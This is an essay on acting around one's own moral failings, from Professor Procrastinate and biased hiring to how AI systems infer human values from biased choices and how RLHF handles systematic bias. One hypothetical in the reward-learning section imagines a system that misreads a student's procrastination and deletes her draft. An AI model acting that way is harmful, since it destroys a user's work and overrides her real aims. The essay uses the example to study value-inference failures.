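Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the example of Professor Procrastinate famous in 1986, adapting an earlier case by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper she will soon present to a possible employer. He can write excellent comments, but if he agrees, he will keep putting it off and never write them. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else.

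| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the comments | She gets a first-rate job offer |
| Declines | She gets a second-rate job offer |
| Agrees and writes nothing | She gets no offer |

Actualists think that what a person ought to do depends on what would happen if she did it, including what she would freely do afterwards. If Procrastinate agreed, the student would get no offer, so actualists conclude that Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists think that a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. Procrastinate's best course starts with agreeing, so they conclude that he ought to agree. Both sides accept that he could write the comments, but they disagree about whether that should count when he wouldn't write them.

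The main objection to possibilism is that someone who does as it requires may bring about the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilism requires, the student gets no comments, and possibilists would have to give the same verdict if her life depended on them. They reply that his unconditional duty is to agree and write, but that he also has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. This makes the view more plausible, but the conditional duty is the one he needs to know about when he answers the student.

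Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by having bad characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, although he could easily kill nobody. According to actualism, he ought to kill one now.

The actualists Jackson and Pargetter try to soften this result by saying that what a person ought to do depends on which options we compare. Between agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. Among complete courses of action, he ought to agree and then write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he agreed, so if he did agree and write, he would have no duty to decline. This doesn't settle which duty he should act on, and it commits Jackson and Pargetter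 to denying that someone who ought to agree and write ought to agree.

Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, thinks that both views have absurd results because ordinary morality is inconsistent. He finds three claims in it that conflict:

1. If a trait of yours would lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have a decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, unless avoiding it means sacrificing something more important.
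2. Whatever you have a decisive moral reason to do is right.
3. A wrong act doesn't become right because you would otherwise freely do something worse.

His example is Bob, a tennis player who has just lost a match and will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. The first two claims imply that Bob is right to walk off the court. The third implies that walking off is still wrong, because it is rude and a violent temper doesn't excuse rudeness. Baker tries giving up each claim in turn and finds that each choice creates a problem. If we give up the first, for example, a man who overeats would have no reason to keep junk food out of his house, although this kind of self-management is a basic part of practical reasoning.

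### A manager who expects to be unfair

Bias can put a manager in much the same position as Professor Procrastinate. Suppose she compares her past scores with her colleagues' and finds that she consistently rates black applicants lower than they do, for no reason she can defend. She has a new pile of applications to read. It would be best to read them unedited and judge them fairly. It would be almost as good to have an assistant remove names and anything else that suggests race, although this would also remove some useful information, such as which schools the applicants attended. The worst option is to read them unedited and judge them unfairly, which she expects to do if she sees the names.

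An actualist would tell her to have the names removed. A possibilist who thinks she could judge fairly would tell her to leave them in, and the black applicants would pay for her failure. A real manager can't be sure what she will do, so she has to consider how likely she is to fail. *Probabilism* offers an alternative to both views for people who believe that the future is open. For a simple calculation, suppose that a fair reading of the full applications is worth 100, a reading without names 90, and an unfair reading 40. If *p* is the chance that she judges fairly with the names in front of her, she should leave them in only if

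100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 90

This requires *p* to be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. With these figures, even a manager who would be fair four times out of five should have the names removed.

The objection to actualism is stronger when the manager's second-best option harms someone. Suppose she is so prejudiced that she would bully any black employee she hired. If the best applicant is black, and being bullied would be worse for him than not getting the job, actualism implies that she ought to reject him. But he could fairly complain that she owed him both the job and decent treatment, and that her willingness to bully him is no reason to deny him the job. No one would have a similar complaint if she removed applicants' names.

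The two views are closer on unnoticed bias than on procrastination. Procrastinate could write the comments just by sitting down and doing it, but the manager may sincerely try to be fair and still fail, because she can't tell when race is affecting her impression. If trying wouldn't work, she arguably can't read the full applications fairly, so a possibilist should also tell her to remove the names. The views still differ when she knows what tempts her and could resist it, as when a friend's son applies for the job.

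Even in that case, possibilism gives too little weight to safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could donate to charity tomorrow either way, but he will donate only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, because playing and then donating would be as good as reading and then donating. It would likewise permit the manager to judge her friend's son without a safeguard, as long as she could be fair to the other applicants.

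A third group of views, called securitism, considers only what a person can ensure through her present intentions. If the manager could prevent the bullying by firmly resolving to behave decently, she ought to do so and hire the applicant. She may plan around her failing only if no present resolution would work. This seems better than either original view, but critics point out that it still excuses people whose present intentions cannot overcome their vices.

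Baker objects that people who plan around their own vices treat their agency as something outside themselves, as if someone else would throw Bob's punch. He allows that this is less obviously a fault when the problem is a pathology. An association that the manager never chose and can't observe operating seems closer to a pathology than to Bob's temper. She can honestly treat it as a fact about her situation, as a short-sighted person treats her eyesight.

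### Error by one's own standards

So far the case assumes that judging by race would be a mistake. In *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing*, Herman tries to explain what makes such an act an error by the manager's own standards, whether or not those standards are correct. On the simplest account, an act is an error insofar as it frustrates the person's moral ends. Herman rejects this account because of a case in which Justine, who values retributive justice, wrongly believes that Iona is a murderer and so adopts the moral end of having her executed. Sentencing Iona to death would achieve that end, so the account implies that the sentence is not an error, even though Iona is innocent.

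The case doesn't quite refute the simple account. Justine wants Iona executed only because she wants murderers punished, and executing an innocent woman frustrates that more basic end. Someone could therefore keep the simple account but apply it only to basic ends. But basic ends can conflict too. Herman describes a person who ranks avoiding harm above liberty, liberty above fairness, and fairness above avoiding harm. At least one of these preferences has to change before her ends can serve as a consistent standard, and there are several ways to change them.

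Herman's solution is to judge acts by the ends of an idealised self, the person one would be with better information and reasoning. An idealised Justine would know that Iona was innocent and would not want her executed. The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case about reasons for action, in which a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is a harmless drink. He wouldn't want it if he knew what it was.

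It is hard to improve the idealised self without turning it into a stranger. Knowledge of the relevant facts seems a safe improvement. Calmness is more doubtful, because strong feelings may drive a person's moral commitments. A theorist could also add compassion, impartiality or reverence for authority. But someone who thought authority deserved no reverence would have no reason to regard as her own the ends of an idealised self that revered it as much as possible, a problem Herman calls alienation. Proposals to align AI systems with what idealised people would want raise the same difficulty.

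Herman adapts his answer from Connie Rosati's work on what is good for a person. The agent's own view of what counts as an improvement determines what her idealised self is like, so someone who gives no weight to authority has an idealised self who gives it none either. Herman relies on what the actual person would accept under "ordinary optimal conditions", because having another idealised self choose the improvements would lead to a regress. His final definition is that an act is an error insofar as it frustrates the moral ends of the agent's idealised self, which is the agent with the improvements she would consider morally authoritative under those conditions.

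This definition gives the right answer about the manager because it refers to the idealised self's ends rather than its behaviour. The philosopher Michael Smith used the tennis example to show why this distinction matters. A perfect version of Bob would walk over and shake hands, but the actual Bob should not. The manager's idealised self could read the full applications without being unfair, but she would still want the actual manager to remove the names, because both want the applicants to get a fair hearing.

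The definition works less well as a measure of moral agency. Suppose a forger had given Justine evidence of Iona's guilt that would have convinced any careful judge. The sentence would still be an error on Herman's account, but it wouldn't show a defect in Justine's reasoning or her ability to respond to moral reasons. Errors reduce a person's agency only if they come from how she thinks, so Herman needs to distinguish those errors from ones due to bad luck.

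Letting people choose their own improvements also means some prejudices survive. A man who thinks sympathy for other races clouds judgement won't count more sympathy as an improvement. If his racism doesn't depend on factual mistakes or incoherence, his idealised self will share it. Herman can accept this, because he is measuring how well people live up to their own morality. Bias that distorts people's view of what would improve them would be a more serious problem, because the standard for finding their errors would then depend on one of those errors. "Ordinary optimal conditions" are supposed to exclude such distortions, but Herman says little about what those conditions are.

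### Recognising one's own bias

People are poor at recognising their own biases. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Their participants thought they were less susceptible than the average American to a range of biases. In another study, the researchers asked participants to compare themselves with their peers, then told those who had rated themselves highly that people tend to do this. Only about a quarter accepted that their ratings had been too favourable. In a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than average.

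Knowing that a method is biased may not help much either. In a 2014 experiment by Pronin and colleagues, participants judged the quality of paintings, some after looking at the name of the supposed artist. Those who looked gave higher ratings to paintings with famous names. They acknowledged that looking at the names was a biased way to judge, but still tended to describe their own ratings as objective. A manager who has heard of implicit bias may therefore believe that she can read names without being influenced by them. Checking her past scores would give her better evidence of whether she can.

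### Comparing options and changing places

Changing how people make a decision can reduce the effect of their bias even if they never recognise it. Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman (2016) asked participants to act as employers and choose people for a mathematical or a verbal task. The employers saw each candidate's sex and previous score, and earned more if the person they chose did well. When they considered one candidate at a time, they relied partly on stereotypes about which sex was better at the task, and 51 per cent chose a candidate with the weaker score. When they compared a man and a woman side by side, 8 per cent did.

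This comparison worked because the candidates had scores on the same kind of task. In Herman's story, Rachael could compare both applicants and still relied on her gut feeling. Comparing people side by side probably helps less when there is no common measure, since a vague feeling that one of them "fits" can still decide the choice. In moral cases, it may also be unclear which answer is better. Sager's participants reversed their ranking of two ways of killing when they judged the two together, but no previous test score could show which ranking was right.

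Another method is to imagine not knowing whom a decision will help or harm. The philosopher John Rawls called this reasoning behind a veil of ignorance and used it to work out principles for a just society. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether it changes moral judgements. In one experiment, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the Push version of the trolley problem. They said what they would want for themselves, knowing that they would have a five-in-six chance of living if the man was pushed and a one-in-six chance otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing the man than participants who had not done the exercise.

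Across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang and colleagues found similar shifts, including in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. A further experiment with 735 participants tested whether impartiality caused the shifts or just thinking about probabilities did. Participants considered a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which gave each of the ten people equal weight. The other group imagined having a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but the first group later supported saving the pedestrians more than the second did.

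The exercise made participants more utilitarian, which counts as a correction only if the utilitarian answer is better. A deontologist could say that it taught them to overlook what is wrong with pushing a man to his death. The evidence that the veil reduces self-serving judgement is more convincing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans about a hospital's last ventilator (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. Older participants tended to oppose giving it to the younger patient, but came to favour doing so after imagining that they might be either patient. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 gave the same result.

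If older participants' views depended on their own age, and they thought it should be irrelevant, the exercise removed an uncontested bias. That doesn't show that the younger patient should get the ventilator. The older patient would gain 15 years and the younger one 55, so someone with an equal chance of being either can expect 27.5 years if the younger patient gets it and 7.5 if the older one does. The exercise therefore favours the younger patient if people consider only their own expected years of life. Somebody who believes in "first come, first served" may reasonably think that it leaves out the older patient's claim.

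### Consistency reasoning

People might also correct their moral beliefs by looking for inconsistencies among them. In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that this process plays a large part in moral progress. In what they call consistency reasoning, a person notices that she has judged two cases differently although she sees no morally relevant difference between them, and she revises the judgement that is harder to defend. For example, people who learn more about a group they have excluded may find no reason to treat its members worse than members of their own group.

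Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that the evidence does not show that this process improves moral beliefs. Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about order effects in trolley problems, including Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies of philosophers. They suggest that people who first judge the case of pushing the man then notice that diverting the trolley is similar, and adjust their second answer to match. But none of the papers tested this explanation, and there are others. The change was also small. In one study, judging the pushing case first moved ratings of the other case by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much less than people change their minds when they come to believe that slavery is wrong.

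Small changes could add up if people reasoned about moral questions often and the effects lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that track whether changes due to moral reasoning last, and there is little good evidence of how often people reason about morality in everyday life. Most experiments that encouraged or prevented reflection also found no significant effect on moral judgement. But almost 80 per cent of the studies in one review used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which may be poor evidence of how people come to accept equality.

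History doesn't settle whether accurate information improves people's moral attitudes. Kumar and Campbell argue that attitudes improved as more accurate information about excluded groups became available. Rehren and Blunden reply that this argument requires the same people to have learned the facts first and changed their moral views afterwards, which nobody has shown. People who are already more tolerant may seek out members of other groups and then learn about them. Education or rising incomes might also improve both knowledge and attitudes. Even where contact between groups reduces prejudice, it seems to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy.

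Rehren and Blunden conclude that we don't know whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They mean progress across whole societies, so an individual may still correct a belief by finding a contradiction in it. But removing a contradiction isn't always an improvement. When Small and colleagues taught people that they give more to identified victims, for example, donations evened out because people gave less to the identified girl. A manager who notices that she is lenient with white applicants and strict with black ones could become consistent by being unfairly strict with everyone.

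### Whether outside correction is enough

Since reflection is unreliable, many people can best correct a bias by changing their procedures. This may not be enough, however. A manager who removes names from applications protects the applicants, but she keeps the bias and may show it in other situations. Rettler and Rettler argue that people have an epistemic duty, a duty about how they form beliefs, to get rid of at least some of their implicit biases, because the biases prevent them from meeting their other epistemic duties.

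Blind review has practical limits too. As *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Biases* points out, the bias that affects how someone evaluates a CV may differ from the one that makes her tense in conversation with a black applicant, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. Removing names can also backfire. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon published in 2015, firms that had volunteered to take part became less likely to interview minority applicants when they received anonymous CVs. These firms seem to have been unusually well disposed towards minorities, and without names they could no longer make allowances for gaps in an applicant's record that might be due to disadvantage.

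*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* distinguishes *ante hoc* interventions, which come before a decision, from *post hoc* ones, which come after it. A manager could intervene *post hoc* by adjusting her scores. If her scores for black applicants are on average 6 points too low, and her errors have a variance of 8, adding 6 points to each score would reduce the mean squared error from 44 to 8. But she would need a reliable estimate of her bias, and if the estimate were wrong, the correction would be unfair to others.

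These limits concern how well the remedies work, but whether using them is enough for moral agency depends on why a person uses them. The manager who checks her scores and has the names removed knows that race is irrelevant, sees that it is affecting her judgement, and changes what she does. She has recognised a moral reason and acted on it, although she did so before reading any applications. This counts against the third premise of the argument from bias, that people whose judgement is biased in this way lack the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. It would be odd to call her less of a moral agent than someone who wrongly believes she is impartial.

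Another manager might receive applications without names only because company policy requires it. Her decisions could be equally fair, but we can learn almost nothing from them about her capacity to respond to moral reasons. If the policy changed, she might discriminate without hesitation. So besides following a fair procedure, a person has to be able to see its purpose and to look for a similar one where no one has provided one.

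No procedure could do all of this for her either. Before a blind review, somebody has to make the moral judgement that race should be hidden and experience should not. A person who got every such judgement wrong, or who could never see why a safeguard was needed, would lack moral agency however well other people's rules controlled her behaviour. But moral agency doesn't require making every decision without help. If the manager who removed the names later wonders whether she also gives her white employees the better assignments, and asks a colleague to check, she is using the capacity that, according to the argument from bias, she lacks.

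## Inferring what people value from biased choices

The manager who checked her scores could recognise her bias because she knew she was trying to be fair. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't know this. A computer program trained on the scores might infer that she wants to be fair but misjudges black applicants, or that she prefers white applicants and scores them higher. Both explanations predict the same scores for the next pile of applications, but if the program will choose applicants on her behalf, it matters a great deal which one it uses.

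Many AI systems learn from human behaviour because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a person's goals from what they do. Companies that build chatbots use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of two answers from a language model they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the people making the comparisons share a bias, the scores will probably reflect it.

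### Reward functions and planners

Researchers in this field explain behaviour using two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what an agent values by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Forgetfulness, bias and good judgement are all features of the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

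Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle what the two parts are. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that she already knows what the person would do in every situation. If π is this complete pattern of behaviour, a planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain it whenever

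*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose a donor gives $20 after reading a letter about one named child, and $10 after reading one about two unnamed children. This pattern, called the identifiable victim effect, may be rare, but one such donor is enough for the argument. At least four explanations fit everything she does.

| What she values | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Every child equally | Fairly well, but names sway her | Send her money where it helps most children |
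| Giving exactly as she does | Perfectly | Leave her donations alone |
| Not giving as she does | As badly as possible | Stop her donations |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores her values | Nothing would help or harm her |

The last three are easy to construct for any behaviour. A model can make the donor perfectly rational by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always picks the action with the highest reward. Changing every 1 to −1 and using a planner that always picks the lowest reward makes her perfectly anti-rational without changing her behaviour. A planner that produces π whatever the reward function is also fits, even if all the rewards are 0.

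Reversing both the planner and the values in any explanation also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The sensible explanation in the first row therefore has a counterpart in which the donor wants children to go without help but pursues that goal badly, in a complicated way.

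Watching the donor for longer can't show which of these explanations is right, because they predict the same behavior in every situation. Economists have a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results going back to 1993 showing that, without further restrictions, people's choices don't determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and concern for the future.

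Acting cautiously doesn't reliably protect a system either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, suppose the system must send the donor's money to one of two charities, and she values one at 1 and the other at −1. Choosing the wrong charity loses 2 compared with the right one. If the system knows nothing about which she prefers, it can do no better than toss a coin, which loses 1 on average.

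Armstrong and Mindermann consider their result an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is apt, but the "ought" here concerns only what the donor values. A correct answer would not settle whether her values are right.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The explanation on which the donor chooses as badly as possible certainly seems far-fetched. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't reliably lead to the true explanation. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Their argument runs as follows:

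1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that explain the behaviour can generate the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into the perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational or fixed-habit explanation. So these are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A reasonable explanation must also specify which of the person's choices are mistakes, and how serious they are. This takes a lot of further information.
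4. So a reasonable explanation is probably more complex than the other three.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how people judge rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft called the conjecture a strong and unjustified assumption, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing after reading their reply.

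The third step is still open to doubt. A reasonable explanation may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. If behaviour really results from something like a planner acting on values, the shortest program for the behaviour might describe that planner and those values, which would make the reasonable explanation as simple as any other. Even then, Occam's razor could hardly justify much confidence that the donor wants children to be helped, because the mirror-image explanation, on which the donor wants the opposite, is only two minus signs longer.

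When two explanations fit the same evidence, the choice between them can matter more for preferences than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but an engineer could use either to launch a satellite. Two explanations of the donor's behaviour can agree about everything she will do and still disagree about how to help her. A reader's comment on the same page gives a more alarming example. One system might infer that a person drinks coffee by mistake and would prefer to do without it, while another might infer that her mistake is not taking heroin, since she would want it if she tried it.

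Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also counts how long a program takes to run. Someone could rule out the three strange explanations by hand, but others are easy to construct, such as one in which the donor is perfectly rational on weekdays and follows a fixed habit at weekends.

### Assumptions that could settle the question

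Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that no observation of behaviour could establish. They add that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. A familiar example is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and consistent.

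The principle of charity rules out the explanation that the donor always does the opposite of what she wants, but it doesn't show whether she is biased. A system that takes the principle as far as assuming she is fully rational must rule out bias and conclude that one named child matters more to her than two unnamed ones.

The obvious way to find out is to ask her. She might say that all children matter equally and that the photograph swayed her too much. But her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that it shows her values better than her donations do. This assumption seems reasonable, and the idea of an uncontested bias depends on it, since that idea treats the standards people state on reflection as their own. However, it is not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order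 of the questions.

They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, as if he had it. She stays in the game. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the cards, which make it likely that she will win. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by losing, and is going by his confidence. Her values in these two cases are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or the opponent's behaviour, but we would still have to know what its variables stood for. With a human player, we would have to know what her brain states stand for, which is much harder.

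Another suggestion is to intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes. She will think it succeeds 60 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). Her choices will then follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no test based on the choices alone can tell these two users apart better than guessing.

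An observer who can interfere with the results may do better. In Biechy and colleagues' model, confirmation bias makes people discount failures more heavily the more confident they are in an option. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it and a biased one will probably stick with it. But the observer must already have an accurate model of the bias, and the test can fail for biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs. The observer also assumes that the user wants to succeed, so the method identifies a bias in someone whose goal is already known. To apply it to the donor, the observer would first have to decide what counts as a failure for her.

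### How the standard model treats bias as noise

In practice, engineers usually assume that people are roughly rational. RLHF relies on a formula for how likely a person is to prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = logistic(β(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Here *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, measures how consistently a person's choices follow the reward function. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β increases, she becomes more likely to choose the better answer. If *a* is better by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

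As long as β is positive, the formula implies that in any given comparison, people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. It therefore allows for random mistakes, which average out as the system collects more data, but not for systematic bias.

The Linda problem shows what goes wrong. Suppose 85 per cent of the people comparing answers prefer the one that says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward that best fits their choices:

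*r*(wrong answer) − *r*(right answer) = ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ β ≈ 1.73 ÷ β

With β at 1, the wrong answer comes out better than the right one by 1.73. Lowering β to 0.5, which is supposed to represent less reliable people, raises that margin to 3.47. No positive value of β puts the right answer ahead, and more data would only make the system more confident in the mistake.

A negative β would reverse the ranking, but it would also imply that people prefer the worse answer in every other comparison. The formula has a small version of the mirror-image problem. Its predictions depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. Engineers who require β to be positive are making a normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

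The model is also an odd description of people, whose minds are limited. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone whose choices fit the formula perfectly would have to know exactly how good each option was.

### Modelling particular biases

For about a decade, researchers have tried to model people's particular biases instead of treating people as generally unreliable. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system that treats her smoking as nearly rational could predict it very well and still be wrong about what she values.

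Their own system allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available soon. In a simple version of this model, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. A person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since 100 is more than 110 ÷ 2. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110 ÷ 32 is more than 100 ÷ 31. When the 30th day arrives, she switches to preferring the $100.

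Evans and colleagues tested the system on a simulated person who walks through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. In three episodes, she ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the explanation that she prefers the café but sometimes gives in to temptation on the way. Given similar routes and prior evidence that the walker liked the café, 120 human participants also rated temptation as the best explanation. This suggests that the system copied an ordinary human way of interpreting behaviour, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct, since the simulated walker had no real preferences to check it against.

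The wrong model of bias can be as misleading as no model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

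Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid in search of rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how they planned. They then tested how much of the available reward an ideal planner could collect using the inferred reward function.

| Assumption about the simulated people | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
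| They are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| They are rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Their goals in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| Their planning is close to rational | 86.4% |
| No such starting assumption | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, the system learned the planner and the rewards together. The two versions differed only in that the one with 86.4 per cent started from a planner trained to be rational. The version without that start was much better at predicting behaviour. When the simulated person had no bias, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of her moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that assumed she was nearly rational. Yet its inferences about her goals were almost useless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

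The best results came from assuming that some goals are known, which is sometimes realistic. A tennis player presumably wants to win the game she is serving in. The employers in Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman's experiment were paid to choose well, so their stereotyped choices probably went against their aims. But Shah and colleagues also had to assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption. Someone who judges badly when hiring may judge well when giving to charity. Their neural network also introduced errors. For a simulated person without biases, it recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, whereas an exact model of her planning recovered 98 per cent.

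If a system has the right model of a bias, the bias can be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares far-sighted and short-sighted drivers approaching a slower car. A driver who plans far ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether or not she cares about speed, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she does. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in lane. In the paper's simulations, most of the biases tested could make goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the system had the right model. But treating a biased person's mistakes as random could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the system's initial guess.

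Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Asking participants what they valued would have required assuming that their answers were free of the biases being studied. The results therefore show how valuable a correct model of bias would be, but not how to tell whether a model is correct.

### Giving biased comparisons less weight

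Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid modelling each bias in detail. They let the rationality parameter vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the person's preference, and the system then sets

β = logistic(*k*(θ − *D*))

The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. Suppose *k* is 10, θ is 0.5, and the preferred answer is better by 2. For a comparison with *D* = 0.2, β is logistic(3), or about 0.95, and the predicted chance that a person would prefer the better answer is logistic(0.95 × 2), or about 0.87. For a comparison with *D* = 0.8, β is about 0.05 and the predicted chance is about 0.52. That is close to chance, so the system learns very little from the comparison.

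When the reward model initially scores two answers equally, each comparison changes the scores by an amount proportional to β. A comparison with *D* = 0.8 has about a twentieth of the influence of one with *D* = 0.2. If three people make the biased choice and one makes the right choice, the three have a combined influence of roughly 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is less than the one person's 0.95. A single low β for everybody wouldn't let the right choice prevail, because it would weaken all four choices equally.

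The judge has to assess the person's answer as well as the question. Many people get the Linda problem wrong, but a correct answer is especially useful, and a system that distrusted every answer to a tricky question would discard it. When Horter and colleagues used only the question, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They reduced each question to one correct answer and one biased answer, then generated artificial preferences that usually favoured the biased one. On the larger set of about 29,000 cases, a language model with no extra training chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did so after training.

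| Biased preferences for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learned almost nothing about which answer was better when the preferences were evenly split, and it learned the bias when most were biased, as the standard formula predicts. Other fixed values of β did no better. The adjusted method did far better at every ratio, and it didn't significantly reduce the model's accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness. On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the adjusted method scored 49.2 per cent and fixed values scored 9 or 10 per cent, but the adjusted method's advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

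The method's success depends on the judge's accuracy. On the larger set, the judge identified the biased answer 82 per cent of the time. For the 21 types of bias on which it was more than 85 per cent accurate, training with the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most one point.

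Horter and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their system learned to avoid biases without privileged information about them. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger set to correct the judge where it tended to point the wrong way, and they chose *k* and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones. On the larger set they chose *k* = 30, which makes the formula close to an on-off switch. The labels and the judge supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

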